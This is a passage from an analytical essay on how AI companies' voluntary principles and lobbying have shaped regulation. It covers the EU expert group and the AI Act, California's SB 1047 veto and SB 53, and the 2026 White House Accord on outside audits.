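The results weaken the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with evidence in public comments, but they don't show that business comments have little influence. An official may give more weight to one paragraph from Google than to 20 references from a professor. Tran and colleagues review earlier research on other American rules, which found that businesses had disproportionate influence on the final texts. The business category also includes any firm that commented on AI, so we can learn little from it about the leading labs.

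Tran and colleagues found that businesses' own work made up 16% of the research businesses cited, while university research made up 40%. These results don't support the claim in their discussion that businesses "most often refer to their own research". Nearly two-thirds of the business self-citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, but there were only 117 self-citations. Tran and colleagues have better support for their criticism that companies call for "evidence-based policymaking" and then submit little evidence.

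### How Europe went from ethics guidelines to a law

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI and then advise on policy. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that 23 of them came from companies such as Google, IBM and Nokia. Lobbying associations brought industry's total to 26, half of the group, and four members were experts in ethics.

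The group asked Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines" that AI in Europe must never cross. They proposed four: research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by facial recognition, and AI whose identity as AI is concealed. Industry members pushed to delete the term "red lines", and the final guidelines describe "tensions" that developers should weigh. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated".

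Industry did not cause every deletion, however. Bergmann, who worked for a company, helped to write the red lines. The group dropped a section on long-term risks, including superintelligence, after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if it stayed. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who led the industry's main lobbying association in Brussels, praised the group's diversity in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019). Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was "not proud" of, but also the best in the world, in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*.

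Metzinger's most serious charge was that companies prolong ethical debates to delay laws. Häggström (2019), a Swedish mathematician who had worked with him on parts of the text that the group rejected, quoted him as saying that industry cultivates such debates "to buy time". Klöver and Fanta report one actual delay. The group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines on time, and it had not resumed when they came out the following April. The companies benefited from this five-month delay, but the group's own deadline is enough to explain it.

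The guidelines did not replace a law. Two of the group's ethicists were disappointed by the Commission's white paper of February 2020, and wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. But in April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, and based some of the requirements for high-risk systems on the group's work.

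Three of the four red lines that industry had kept out of the voluntary guidelines appeared five years later in the final Act of 2024. The Act bans social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public, with exceptions, and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. It does not cover military AI. Metzinger, who had strongly criticised the guidelines, told Forschung & Lehre (2021) that Europe's basic idea of insisting on ethical standards was exactly right.

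### Lobbying over general-purpose models

Companies had more success with the rules for general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The Commission's 2021 proposal was mostly about particular uses of AI, and the European Parliament later added duties for the companies that build the models. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency and also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days. Wei and colleagues observe that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

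The French start-up Mistral used a different argument. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. France wanted a European rival to the American labs, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of models like Mistral's follow codes of conduct instead of the duties the European Parliament wanted. The three governments did try to replace law with self-regulation, but their main reason was industrial rivalry, and they did not need to believe that companies' principles were working.

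They only partly succeeded. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to publish a summary of their training data. It exempts many open models from some of these duties. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

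The threshold greatly affects who has to comply. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a language model is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of learned values in the model and *D* is the number of word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion learned values, trained on 10 trillion fragments, takes about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. A model twice as large, trained on the same data, takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. If the threshold were ten times higher, both models would be below it. One of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies had tried to raise the threshold. Such a change is easy to make in a private meeting, and few voters would notice it.

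In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of company influence in 100 articles published around the final negotiations over the Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 instances that fitted known patterns of regulatory capture. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is "red tape". Both rely on the idea that people lose something good when a law slows AI down. The promise of benefit may therefore matter in Brussels mostly as an assumption behind complaints about bureaucracy.

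The count shows that such arguments were common in coverage of these events, but it can't show that they changed the text of any regulation. Articles about AI negotiations naturally mention lobbying. An argument that fits a pattern of regulatory capture may also be correct, since some regulation does stifle innovation.

### Why Europe began to delay its own rules

The Act came into force in August 2024, and most of its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply two years later. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That October the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, openly called for deregulation, according to Birhane and colleagues. The following month the Commission proposed to postpone many of the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027.

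This delay fits the critics' theory better than the ethics guidelines do, but company messages were only one of its causes. The bodies that write technical standards for the Act were running late, which made it harder for companies to comply. The Trump administration was pressing Europe to loosen its technology rules, and European leaders were worried about slow growth. Several of the companies that wanted a pause mainly use AI rather than sell it. They complained about the cost and complexity of the rules, and their case depended little on the claim that AI is good for humanity.

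In February 2025, the Commission also announced that it would withdraw a proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation, because it saw no prospect of agreement. This was a loss for consumer groups, which had been asking about liability since the time of the expert group.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that helps companies with general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed it, while Meta refused. A developer that rejects the code must still obey the law and show compliance another way, so in this case self-regulation supports binding rules.

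### How California vetoed one law and passed another

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued if a model caused a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

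Anthropic asked for changes before it would support the bill, and it won several of them that August. The new version dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and gave the attorney general less power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Its public commitment to safety may have made its requests more persuasive, because it was hard to accuse the company of ignoring the danger.

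OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI warned in a letter that it would slow innovation and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and argued that Congress should make such rules. Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress also objected, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who feared the bill would harm academic research and open models. Li had a financial interest because she had recently founded a start-up backed by Marc Andreessen's investment firm, and the firm also opposed the bill. But many academics without a financial interest agreed with her.

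Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models because of their size, even when they did harmless work, and ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also warned against curtailing "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". With that warning, he made the argument that restricting AI postpones its benefits. But he opened his message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he was clearly considering the industry's economic importance as well. His calendar or his staff's notes might show which consideration mattered more.

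California enacted other AI laws before and after the veto. Newsom had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the month before the veto, and he asked a group that included Li to advise him on frontier models. In June 2025 the group recommended more transparency and independent checking of companies' claims. Wiener used the group's work for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year after the veto.

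SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report serious incidents to the state, and to protect employees who raise concerns. Much of this turns earlier voluntary promises by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind into law. The theory that self-regulation forestalls law would not predict this, but the expert who said that voluntary policies set the agenda would have expected it.

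The law is weaker than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model that caused serious harm. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, that is up to $50 million. The companies' opposition probably contributed to both the weaker law and the year's delay, though a governor worried about jobs and tax revenue might have vetoed SB 1047 even if he had heard nothing about AI's benefits.

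Competition between American states had less effect than the companies had predicted. Three months after California passed SB 53, New York passed a similar law rather than trying to attract developers by not regulating them. OpenAI and Meta did not endorse SB 53, but neither left California after it passed.

### Companies that asked for regulation

Companies sometimes ask for AI laws, and several that de Laat studied had accepted the need for them. A simple version of the forestalling theory can't explain this. Experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that some companies may sincerely care about public safety, while others may want to embarrass a rival or turn their existing practices into a legal minimum that competitors would have to pay to reach.

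The last motive isn't unique to AI. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of health and safety standards, models when firms seek stricter standards for their own products and shows how they can get them by choosing what scientific information to give regulators. A company's request for regulation is therefore weak evidence of public spirit unless the proposed rule would burden the company. In its draft bill for Congress, for example, Anthropic asked for outside evaluation but made it hard for the government to block a model.

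Some defenders of voluntary rules think binding rules are more likely to serve the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislators who rush to regulate AI will depend for expertise on the dominant companies, which have a stake in the outcome. This is a fair warning, but a government that leaves the rules to the companies depends on them even more. It would do better to hire its own experts, as Wei and colleagues recommend.

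*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a different case against a central regulator. It says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies might use a regulator to protect themselves from AI. If so, weak regulation could sometimes protect the public from these other special interests. The rarity of such lobbying by technology companies also makes their requests for strict rules look more sincere.

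### The White House Accord as a live test

The next test is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards.

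Outside auditors could meet Wagner's demand for independent oversight, which most company principles fail to meet. But each company will choose its own auditor, which encourages the lenient audits that critics of Anthropic's draft bill feared. It would help if the auditors published their findings and if someone other than the company could fire them.

The Accord could also make a law less likely. It resembles the broad promise that worked so well in the packaging experiment, since the best-known American developers support it. A member of Congress who wants to avoid the subject can say the companies have already agreed to audits. Any law the new Democratic Congress passes will also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and he can cite his own agreement as a reason to refuse.

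The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 did not prevent a binding rule. Three months after the first companies accepted them, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the commitments gave the public nothing to enforce in its place.

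In California, legislators wrote companies' voluntary frameworks into SB 53 and left out the audits. Congress could now make the Accord's audits compulsory. Companies that have already hired auditors would then find it hard to argue that the requirement is unworkable. If members vote against an audit bill and cite the Accord as their reason, critics will have much more direct evidence than they have now that a voluntary promise kept a law from passing.
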